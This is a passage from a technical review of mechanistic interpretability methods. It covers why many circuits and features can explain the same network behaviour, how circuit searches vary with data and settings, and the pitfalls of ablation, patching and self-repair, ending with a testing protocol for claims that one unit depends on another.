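Researchers who begin with the algorithm look for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. XOR can be computed as (A or B) and not (A and B). Suppose one neuron is a candidate for "A or B". Researchers record its activation on the input (1, 0), then run the network on (0, 0) with that activation inserted. In the algorithm, "A or B" is now true and "A and B" is still false, so the result is 1, and the network should also output 1. A candidate passes if the network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found candidates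 that passed for both.

| What the criteria fail to settle | Count in one XOR network |
| --- | --- |
| Which circuit produces the behaviour | 85 circuits without errors |
| What the neurons of a given circuit compute | 536 interpretations per circuit on average |
| Which algorithm the network runs | both algorithms tested |
| Where in the network an algorithm runs | 159 locations for the two algorithms together |

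Some of these explanations hardly conflict. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. The first two differ only in the output neuron, which computes "not P" in one and "not P, and Q" in the other, where P and Q are the neurons that feed it. These gates give different results only when P and Q are both 0, which none of the four possible inputs produces. The test for algorithms also ruled out most of the candidates in this network, where only four of 56 formulas for XOR passed.

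As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. The larger figures are underestimates, because the program skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one location for one algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

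Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network then had less spare capacity. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports a similar pattern in small networks. Wider layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, and simpler tasks left more redundancy. Penalties that push weights towards zero had only a weak association with uniqueness, so training for sparsity may not help much.

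Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't enumerate all its circuits, but they found 3,209 working circuits in its last layers, which had only three neurons each. Joining any of these to the complete earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network. But these circuits differ only near the output, so they don't show that the network has several ways to recognise a digit.

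### Circuits from resampled data

Enumerating every circuit is infeasible in large networks, so researchers usually run one search and report one circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied how much that circuit depends on the data and the method. They used EAP and its variants on GPT-2 small and two one-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.2. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and "Greater-Than", in which the model has to complete a year so that it is later than one given earlier in the sentence.

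The instability begins with individual edges. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of each edge, measured by intervening on one input at a time, often had a standard deviation across inputs of about half the mean. With EAP's faster estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

They then repeated the whole search on 100 resampled versions of the data, on newly generated data and on paraphrased prompts. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index:

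J = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in at least one of them)

| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated data | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of 100 edges share about 72 edges if their index is 0.561, and about 88 if it is 0.79. Oddly, resampling the same inputs changed the circuits more than new data did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts, while the individual edges vary with the sample. They didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

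Changing the settings had an even larger effect in some cases. On Greater-Than, six of the seven versions of the method run on the instruction-tuned Llama model found circuits with an error of about 0.20. One of these circuits had 10 edges and another had 28, but they shared only about three. Because the two are almost equally faithful, this is an example of the Rashomon effect in a circuit search.

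The results for indirect objects are weaker evidence. The seven circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and overlapped very little, but each gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of inputs. Because all seven fail to match the model, their small overlap doesn't show that several good circuits exist. Two of the seven had the same six edges, yet their errors were 0.69 and 0.82 because they replaced the removed edges with different values. Fidelity therefore depends on the replacement values as well as on the circuit.

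Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the data at least 100 times and reporting the average overlap between the resulting circuits. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also advise reporting how the circuit changes with the settings and the strength of the intervention. In GPT-2 small, the overlap varied most when they altered the prompts with intermediate-strength noise, about 0.2 on their scale.

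They distinguish instability from non-identifiability. A search may return different circuits because it has too little data or uses poor estimates, and both can improve. Non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data. A search can also be perfectly stable while good alternatives exist. In the four-unit example, resampling the rows never produced an equation with h3, although one was nearly as good. To find such alternatives, the search has to avoid the first answer.

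### Circuits with almost nothing in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, designed a search that does this. It starts with DiscoGP, which looks for circuits that work alone when every other edge delivers zero. They call such a circuit a sheaf. After the first search they add a penalty for each edge that an earlier circuit already uses:

loss = fidelity loss + penalty for size + penalty for a remainder that still works + penalty for reused edges

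On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right name every time, but they had only 96 edges in common, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. On eight other language tasks, the index was between 5% and 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, roughly half as many as the real circuits.

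When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the network, the remaining edges produced the right name only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Yet they include 93% of the second circuit, which works perfectly by itself. Either the 96 shared edges are very important, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit when the first is missing.

If a circuit works when everything else is set to zero, that doesn't show what it contributes in normal use, because the network never enters that state by itself. This matters for Chen and colleagues' claim that their circuits all operate during normal use, unlike the backup attention heads found in earlier work, which become active only after a researcher disables the main ones.

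They then ran 20 searches per task. On the indirect-object task, the circuits averaged 929 edges. Together they used 7,382 different edges, of which only 11 were in every circuit. Chen and colleagues regard this overlap as negligible, but 20 random sets of this size would have no edge in common. The 11 edges alone were also enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time.

From these 11 edges, they extracted a circuit with just three. It runs from the input to the first block of neurons, from there to an attention head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output. Alone, it was 86.7% accurate. They also removed these edges from the otherwise complete network:

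| Edges removed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| none | 100% |
| any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| all three | 31.2% |

The network can do without any one of the three edges, but it needs at least two. The edges form a chain, and removing one already breaks it, so it is unclear why removing a second does so much more damage.

The three edges are also harder to avoid as a group. When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three, no search found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. They found good circuits after splitting the task by name order ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary") and searching for each half separately. So whether the group counts as essential depends on how broadly one defines the task.

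Other search methods also gave varied circuits. ACDC's result changed with the order in which it went through the attention heads of a layer, which is arbitrary. EAP's result changed when only the names in the prompts were different. Edge Pruning's result depended on what the circuit had to reproduce. When the circuit only had to get the task right, the least similar pair of circuits for indirect objects had a Jaccard index of 0.06. When it had to match the network's probabilities for all possible next tokens, the index was 0.34. A stricter definition of fidelity shrinks the set of alternatives, though here it still left several.

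Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If the network is roughly linear near the inputs, its preference for the right name is a sum of contributions from edges. Suppose five edges contribute 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The pair 3 and 1 gives the same total as the pair 2 and 2, with no edge in common. Each extra edge doubles the number of subsets, so in a large network many subsets have nearly the same total. The totals needn't match exactly, because the answer changes only if the total moves past the score of the wrong name.

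### Summarising a set of circuits

Someone with 20 circuits can count how often each edge appears and list the edges that appear in all of the circuits or in at least one. In the 20 circuits for indirect objects, each edge that appears in at least one circuit appears in 2.5 on average. These summaries are easy to read but don't show which edges occur together.

In an invented example, a signal enters through edge a and can then take any of three routes, each with two edges: b1 and b2, c1 and c2, or d1 and d2. Any one route is enough to produce the behaviour. Of ten searches for a circuit, four return a with the b route, three with the c route, and three with the d route.

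| Summary | Edges | Signal that reaches the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edges in every circuit | a | none |
| Edges in more than half of the circuits | a | none |
| Each edge scaled by its share of the circuits | all seven, at reduced strength | 34% |
| Edges in any circuit | all seven | 300% |
| The most typical circuit | a, b1, b2 | 100% |

Averaging the ten working circuits produces a circuit that does not work. Edge a keeps its full strength because it is in every circuit, while the b edges have strength 0.4 and the others 0.3. A signal that passes through two of these weaker edges in a row shrinks twice, so the routes together deliver 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34 of what a single complete circuit delivers. Choosing edges individually can also produce a circuit that does not work. For example, a circuit with a, b1 and c2 carries no signal, even though each of its edges appears in some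 working circuit.

The only way to find out whether the edges common to all circuits work by themselves is to run them. In this example they don't, whereas the 11 common edges in GPT-2 small did most of the task. The edges that appear in at least one circuit make up the entire network here, so listing them doesn't explain the behaviour, although it does show what a researcher would have to consider before ruling out alternatives.

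Counting how often edges appear together recovers the missing structure. Edges b1 and b2 always appear together, so they belong to one route. Edges b1 and c1 never do, which suggests that their routes can replace each other. A fair summary would then be "a, and one of three routes". For the three-edge circuit in GPT-2 small, it would be "at least two of these three edges". A table with one number per edge can't express either rule.

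Such groups are hard to identify among thousands of edges, and 20 circuits are too few to establish most of them. A modest alternative is to report the circuit most similar to the others, together with the average overlap. Unlike an average of the circuits, this circuit has been tested. Méloux and colleagues go further and propose estimating a probability for each possible circuit, using the circuits from resampled data as a first approximation.

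### Features that come and go between training runs

All the circuits for GPT-2 small described above connect fixed parts of the model. Attention head 7 in a given layer, for example, is the same object in every study. But learned features can differ between studies, so a map built on them is only as reproducible as the features themselves.

Besides the two training runs compared in the first section, Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia 160M to test whether more runs would soon find all the features. About 35% of the features in a run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and that share was falling only slowly as runs were added.

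Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and many responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or on the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. Much of what varies between runs therefore seems to matter little to the model's overall performance, though a feature that is unimportant on average can still matter for a rare behaviour.

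Together, the directions of the unstable features occupy largely the same part of the activation space in every run. For example, the features from one run might be arrows pointing north and east on a flat surface, while those from another point northeast and southeast. None of the arrows match, but both pairs span the same surface. A map could therefore treat the unstable features as one group, as it can with h1 and h3. But the shared part covers roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, so a single group would be too coarse to explain much.

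Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have been too pessimistic and should make consistency a goal. They pair the features of two runs as well as possible and take the average similarity of the pairs:

consistency = average of |cosine similarity| over all pairs

TopK autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M reached a similarity of 0.80. The rarest features averaged 0.51 and the most common averaged 0.96. A language model also generally judged the explanations of more similar features to be closer in meaning.

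Their theoretical argument assumes that two different combinations of at most k dictionary features never produce the same activations. If that holds, and if the reconstruction is perfect and the data are varied enough, two dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their features. On synthetic data with a dictionary of exactly the right size, TopK recovered the true features with a similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder. Nobody knows the right size for a real network, and when the synthetic-data dictionary was twice as large as necessary, the similarity between runs fell to 0.77, although the dictionary still contained good copies of the true features.

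| Study | Autoencoder | What counts as agreement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paulo and Belrose | TopK, Pythia 160M, 32,768 features | encoder and decoder both match the same partner at 0.7 or more | 42% of features |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | TopK, GPT-2, 16,384 features | decoder matches any feature at 0.7 or more | 75% on average |
| Song and colleagues | TopK, Pythia 160M, 16,384 features | average decoder similarity of pairs | 0.80 |

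These results conflict less than they appear to. The last one is an average similarity, not a share of features, and the first study used a dictionary twice as large, which Paulo and Belrose found reduces agreement. The studies do conflict on autoencoder type, as Paulo and Belrose found older ReLU types more consistent than TopK, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. Part of this difference may be because Song and colleagues chose the settings that made each type most consistent.

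Losses compound in a dependency map, because a connection can reappear only if the features at both ends do. If every feature reappeared with a probability of 75%, independently of the others, both ends of a given connection would reappear in 56% of runs, and all three features of a two-step chain in 42%. Because most features are either very stable or very unstable, the actual rate is higher for some connections and lower for others. A researcher could train several autoencoders and map only the features that keep reappearing. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from such features, and after brief further training these dictionaries reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones. However, rare features would mostly drop out of the map.

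### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that many circuits can explain the same behaviour. On one view, an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and change what the network does. Two different explanations can both meet this standard, just as Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics use different terms but make the same predictions. Paulo and Belrose take this view of features when they call a dictionary a useful decomposition. Chen and colleagues take a similar view of circuits, which they still consider meaningful as examples of how the network can do a task.

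Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which defenders of a method gave this answer. Critics had warned that some interventions activate normally dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation misrepresents how the network works. The defenders replied that the method's explanations still predicted and controlled the behaviour, as they were meant to.

The other view is that understanding a network requires more than predicting its behaviour. If two explanations name different algorithms, at most one can describe the steps the network takes, and successful predictions aren't enough to tell which. Song and colleagues add that claims about causes or safety need stable features, because any circuit built from features that change between training runs is suspect. They also point out that researchers have to interpret an unstable dictionary again after each run.

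Méloux and colleagues leave open which side is right, but discuss stricter criteria. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different candidate because it has one more node. A more demanding rule, from the theory of causal abstraction, requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify everything it leaves out. Another would require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Neither rule is guaranteed to leave only one candidate, and the computations may be infeasible for large networks.

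The first view is reasonable for many purposes, but controlling a model requires more. Suppose a developer tries to stop a behaviour by disabling one edge of a circuit that produces it. In the full GPT-2 small, removing any one of the three edges left the accuracy at 99.8% or more, even though together they form a circuit that does most of the task. To predict that the intervention would fail, the developer would have to know about the other circuits that can produce the behaviour. One working circuit is enough to show how a network can do something, but a claim that the network has no other way to do it is about the whole set of circuits.

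## Checking a dependency map by changing the network

A dependency map shows which units help to predict which others, but not whether one unit influences another. Inferring influence from recorded activations can go wrong in several ways.

The four-unit example has shown a common cause (French text activates both h1 and h3), a near-copy (h3 can replace h1 in the equation for g) and a reversed direction (h1 has an exact equation in terms of g, but changing g by hand doesn't change h1). Some components affect the output only after another component fails, so the recordings don't show what they can do.

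Interventions can settle most of these cases. The researcher runs the network, overwrites one unit's activation, lets the later layers recompute, and compares the target with its value in the normal run. The shuffling test by Fisher and colleagues is similar, but it shuffles a column of the data table and recomputes the equation's output instead of the network's. Shuffling h3 therefore makes any equation that relies on h3 less accurate, whether or not the network uses h3 to compute the target.

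### Replacing one activation

An ablation removes a unit's signal by putting an uninformative value in its place. The usual choices are zero, the unit's mean over many inputs, and its value on a randomly chosen input, which researchers call resampling. Since g is a weighted sum, replacing a unit of weight w and activation h with the value v changes g by w(v − h). The mean squared change is therefore

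- w² × variance, if v is the mean
- 2w² × variance, if v comes from a random input
- w² × (variance + mean²), if v is zero.

Suppose h4 averages 10 and the other three units average zero.

| Unit | Replaced by its mean | Replaced by a random input's value | Set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| h2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.01 |

All three versions expose the false dependence on h3. The equation 0.98 h3 + 0.5 h2 implies that replacing h3 with its mean will produce a mean squared change of 0.96 in g, but the actual change is zero.

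Setting units to zero makes h4 look as important as h1, but most of h4's effect comes from removing its constant contribution of −1 to g, which doesn't depend on the input. h4 may also never equal zero in practice. Replacing a unit's value with its mean avoids both problems here, and resampling always gives the unit a value that it takes on some real input.

Patching also uses a value from another input, but one that the researcher picks for a reason:

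1. Run the network on input A, say a French sentence, and store the unit's activation.
2. Run it on input B, an English sentence, and store the target's activation.
3. Run it on B again with the unit held at its value from A.
4. Compare the target with its value in step 2.

If h1 is 2 on the French sentence and 0 on the English one, patching h1 raises g by 2. Patching h3 doesn't change g. Patching only tests the effect of differences between the two inputs, so patching h1 between two French sentences would show almost no effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that h1 doesn't matter.

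A replacement can also carry too much of the original information. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that reads a table of numbers and writes a formula for it. They replaced the activations of all the components under study and checked whether "sin" was still among the network's three most likely next symbols. When the replacements were averages over 1,000 equations, "sin" was never among the three. When they were averages over versions of the same equation with other operators in place of the sine, it was among them in 24% of cases. When they came from the version with the cosine, the most closely related operator, the figure was 70%. A component could look unimportant in that last test because its replacement still helped the network predict "sin".

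### States the network never reaches

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) uses "counterfactual" for an activation that a component would not naturally take on the given input. Ablation and patching both work by creating such activations. They risk combining the new value with the rest of the layer in a way that no input produces.

This happens in the four-unit example. When h3 is 2, h1 is normally within a few tenths of 1.96. Replacing h1 with its mean of zero puts it almost ten standard deviations from its expected value. This is harmless for g, because g does not depend on h3. But suppose another unit computes ReLU(h3 − h1 − 1). The difference between h3 and h1 normally has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the unit is practically never active. After h1 is ablated, the unit is active on about 16% of inputs, if activations follow a bell curve. The map would gain a dependence on h1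 that plays no part in the network's normal operation.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) construct a similar case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Their small network recognises class A from two patterns of activation, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). They add the average class-A pattern minus the average class-B pattern to each class-B pattern, a common way of testing whether a direction represents a class. The network then classifies both class-B patterns as A, so the test seems to succeed. But while one is classified as A through a neuron that class A normally uses, the other is classified as A only through a neuron that is inactive on every natural pattern of either class.

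The same network shows that averages aren't always safe substitutes. The average of the two class-A patterns is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network's score for it is zero, too low to count as class A. Replacing a whole layer by its average can therefore produce a state that the network doesn't treat as typical of any class.

A patch that looks harmless on one kind of input can also change behaviour on another. Grant and colleagues add a third class to their network, along with a signal from elsewhere in the network. When that signal exceeds 0.75, the patched network switches to the third class, but the unpatched network never does. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range, and repeating the intervention in different contexts. Distance alone doesn't show whether an intervention is harmless, though, since setting h3 to 1,000 is a far more extreme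 change than any above and still doesn't change g.

The software library *reward-lens* (2026) checks patched activations using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations while allowing for correlations. The pair h1 = 0 and h3 = 2 has a distance of about 10, even though each value is ordinary by itself. The library flags patched activations with a distance above 2, and marks them as suspicious if the patch has at least 10% of the original effect. A threshold of 2 suits a single unit, but a natural activation of a component with 64 numbers typically has a distance of about 8, so it would be better to compare with the distances of real activations that the researcher has set aside.

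The strength of an ablation also varies from input to input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure it with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true. Let m be the midpoint between a unit's activations on the two prompts, and Δ its activation on the partner prompt minus its activation on the original. Replacing the activation by v gives the dose

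λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

which is 1 if nothing changes, 0 if the difference between true and false disappears, and −1 if the unit takes its partner's value. For activations of 1 and −1, setting the unit to zero gives a dose of 0. For activations of 4 and 2, the same ablation gives −3, far beyond a reversal. An average over both pairs mixes two different experiments. Mean replacement has the same problem in a milder form, because a pair with a small difference receives a large dose.

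### Comparing with derivatives and weights

Derivatives give a quick estimate of an intervention's effect:

change in target ≈ slope of the target with respect to the unit × change in the unit

For g this is exact, with slopes of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.1. It fails where the slope changes as the input changes. If g's weighted sum were −0.5, the ReLU's output and slope would both be zero, but raising h1 by 2 would still raise g to 1.5. Derivatives are computed on a normal run, so they don't put the network into unnatural states, but they describe only the effects of small changes from that run.

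If no path of weights leads from one unit to another, intervening on the first cannot change the second, so h3 can be rejected at this point without an experiment. This check rules out very few dependences in a language model, because nearly every component has a path to nearly every later one.

Researchers can also use the weights to choose which connections to test first. From the weights alone, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely what one neuron writes aligns with what later units read. In four language models, the rank correlation between this alignment and the strength of the measured effect ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. The alignment doesn't predict the sign of the effect, and it covers only the direct route between the two units.

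### Components that act only after damage

Suppose a unit r outputs the larger of two values, p and q, and p is always larger in normal use. On a typical input, p is 3 and q is 2.5, so r is 3. Setting q to zero doesn't change r. Setting p to zero lowers r by only 0.5, because r then equals q. These single ablations suggest that p matters little and q doesn't matter at all, but setting both to zero lowers r by 3.

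*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer of a language model is removed, another increases its effect to compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same tendency in the late layers of several models and across the whole range of their training text, but describes it as imperfect and noisy.

The best-documented case is GPT-2 small choosing between "Mary" and "John". Three attention heads write the right name to the output, and earlier research had identified eight backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads. The model's margin in favour of the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their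 separate effects.

Their test for a backup compares two ablations of the same candidate:

1. Remove the candidate from the intact network and measure the effect on the output.
2. Remove the main heads, and use this damaged network as the new baseline.
3. Remove the candidate from the damaged network and measure the effect again.
4. Subtract the effect in step 1 from the effect in step 3. A large increase points to a backup.

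Removing a second component after the first distinguishes a backup, such as q, from a bystander, such as h3, which a single ablation can't do. Once p is gone, removing q lowers r by 2.5. Removing h3 has no effect on g, even after h1 is gone.

On GPT-2 small, the test ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score from the intact network did so 67% of the time. Gong and colleagues then checked whether the top-ranked heads did the repair. They removed the main heads and held the top eight candidates at their values from the intact network, so that the candidates couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held random heads instead, although the random result varied a lot. Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation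 was only 0.12.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that such components wake up at all. In their view, many of them push against the main component all the time, and an ablation merely releases the opposition. They tested this on models that judge statements true or false, where one or two "core" neurons account for 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. They varied the dose to the core and measured the contribution of each later unit:

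contribution = constant + γλ

A negative γ means that the unit supports the verdict more as the core's signal weakens. A unit that switches on only after damage, like q, would show no response at first and then a sudden rise. Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were negative. Straight lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

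That is good evidence for a steady response in these units, but Ahmad and colleagues selected them because their weights favour or suppress words about truth, and studied only one task. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law. The measurements by Gong and colleagues also fit a gradual response, since the backups contributed something before the damage and more with each main head removed. Both accounts are reasons to test a unit at several strengths and with its possible substitutes removed.

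### What interventions add to observation

The study by van Breda and Acar compares several ways of finding the components that a network uses. Their program, PATCHES, searches for a small set of attention heads and blocks of neurons that keeps an operator such as the sine among the network's top three choices when averages replace everything else. For each set C it minimises

size of C + 100 × shortfall from the required performance

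This method samples whole sets at once, while the usual greedy search removes one component after another and can get stuck. For the sine, it found 57 components that preserved the full network's top-three accuracy of 100%, and accuracy was zero without them.

Across all operators and settings there were 28 such circuits, and 13 passed three tests. The circuit alone had to perform within 10 percentage points of the full network, the network without the circuit had to score at most 25%, and every component had to be necessary. The circuits were large, with 40–78% of the components. One of the logarithm circuits ranked the right symbol first in 66% of cases by itself, compared with 31% for the full network, so it was a poor description of the network.

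van Breda and Acar then trained probes, small classifiers that try to read information about the output from a component's activations. They sampled ten components inside each circuit and ten outside. Probes usually did better inside, but the difference was rarely significant, and they remained accurate outside. A component can therefore carry information that the circuit doesn't need. It may still matter to the network in another way, since a different circuit could use it.

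They also ranked components by removing each one separately and measuring the change. They call this direct logit attribution, a term that normally refers to a component's direct contribution to the output scores. When they restored components in order of importance, the first 50 brought no improvement for the sine, and a faithful circuit needed almost all of them. Intervening on one component at a time failed here as much as observation did. Backups or components that work only in combination would explain this.

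Observation can fail to single out one subcircuit even in a network small enough to search completely. *Poking and Editing the Circuits* is part of a 2026 series of experiments on a network that had learned XOR, with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs. The two best, numbers 34 and 44, also behaved much like the full network on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range, so comparing outputs wasn't enough to choose between them.

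Changing neurons that a subcircuit shared with the full network slightly favoured subcircuit 34. Extreme values were useless for this comparison because the neurons' outputs level off, so nearly every subcircuit looks right. Extreme changes to neurons outside the subcircuits disrupted the behaviour in both cases, although these neurons supposedly didn't matter.

The sequel, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, swapped activations between inputs, either for a whole subcircuit or for everything around it. Several candidates scored perfectly on tests of the subcircuit itself. Number 34 came out ahead only after further tests of whether the rest of the network could produce the answer without the subcircuit, or spoil the answer. Even then, versions of number 34 with the same neurons but different connections had identical scores. The interventions narrowed the choice of neurons but did not settle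 the connections, which a dependency map is meant to show.

### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can check the test itself by applying it to a network whose workings they already know. They can write a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, and use a tool called Tracr to compile it into weights. The program then determines which components depend on which. *InterpBench* (2024) warns that compiled networks are too unlike trained ones to be used for tuning an evaluation method. It instead proposes networks with a planted circuit, which are new transformers trained to carry out the same computation in the same places. Their weights and activations are more natural than those of compiled networks.

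To test a dependency map this way, a researcher would record activations from a network with planted connections, run the equation searches, and compare the resulting map with those connections. The comparison would show what share of the planted connections the map includes and what share of its entries are false. Nobody appears to have measured these rates yet.

Success on a planted circuit wouldn't guarantee success on other networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes the concern that results on synthetic networks may not transfer to naturally trained ones. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for ordinary transformers. Failure on a planted circuit is more informative, because if a method misses connections in a network built to have them, there is little reason to trust it on a harder network.

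*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal tests to six published circuits. The two that researchers had built into synthetic networks closely matched the ideal properties of a circuit. The four found in trained transformers did not strictly meet them but were far from random sets of components.

The result also depends on the choice of test. Many evaluations keep all outgoing connections of the selected components, including ones the search never identified, which can make a circuit look better than it is. Changing the kind of ablation can even reverse the ranking of search methods, so the toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports several checks instead of one number.

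### Controls and repetition

Méloux and colleagues warn that a method may produce a convincing map where there is nothing to find. They call these "dead salmon" results, after a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish. Different controls guard against different versions of this mistake.

Shuffling the target's activations across inputs breaks every relationship between the target and the other units. The searches will still return equations and interaction rates, so the comparison has to use accuracy on held-out inputs. If equations fitted to the real activations are no more accurate than those fitted to the shuffled ones, that row of the map gives no evidence of dependencies.

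Comparing the trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture shows whether training produced a pattern. Units in the untrained network also depend on one another, through random weights, and interventions will confirm those dependencies. If a claimed group of related units appears just as clearly in untrained networks, it reflects the architecture or the inputs more than what the network has learned.

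A control for an intervention should do about as much damage as the intervention itself. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real group in depth, harm to the task, and size of the change to the output. Removing these groups didn't reveal the known backups. The ranking scored 0.40, where guessing gives 0.50, so the original result wasn't just a general response to damage.

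New data can overturn a result that passed every earlier check. Van Breda and Acar searched for circuits on 100 equations per operator and tested them on 400 others. The circuits from their own method scored about the same on both sets, but two from the greedy search were incorrect on the new equations.

### A testing protocol

These checks can be combined into a protocol for a claim of the form "unit A depends on unit B".

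1. Before intervening, write down the kind of input, the predicted change in A, and the smallest change that would matter.
2. Look for a path of weights from B to A. If there is none, stop.
3. On new inputs, replace B by its mean and by values from other inputs. Check that the resulting states are close to natural ones, and compare the change in A with the prediction.
4. Repeat the test at several strengths, and on the inputs where B is most active.
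5. Hold the units between B and A at their normal values to see whether B acts directly or through them.
6. Remove the likely substitutes for B and test B again.
7. Run the controls, then repeat the procedure with new data.

Each part of the claim needs its own condition for failure:

| Claim | Result that would reject it |
| --- | --- |
| B affects A in normal use | With natural replacement values and no other damage, the whole confidence interval for the change in A lies below the chosen minimum |
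| B is a backup for A | Removing B makes no difference even after its likely substitutes are gone |
| The equation describes B's effect | The change in A differs from the prediction by more than a margin fixed in advance |
| B acts on A directly | The effect disappears when the units in between stay at their normal values |
| B matters more than comparable units | Units with similar variance, chosen at random from the same layer, change A just as much |
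| Training created the dependence | Untrained networks show an equally strong one |

Suppose the minimum for g is 1% of its variance, a mean squared change of 0.0126. Units h1 and h2 pass easily. Unit h3 fails both alone and after h1 is removed, so the map should drop it no matter how often it appears in the equations.

Unit h4 also fails because its effect is 0.01, even though it is connected to g. The test rejects only the claim that h4 matters on average. If h4 were rarely active, it could still matter a great deal on the few inputs that activate it. A researcher who cares about those inputs would need to set a separate minimum for them in step 1.
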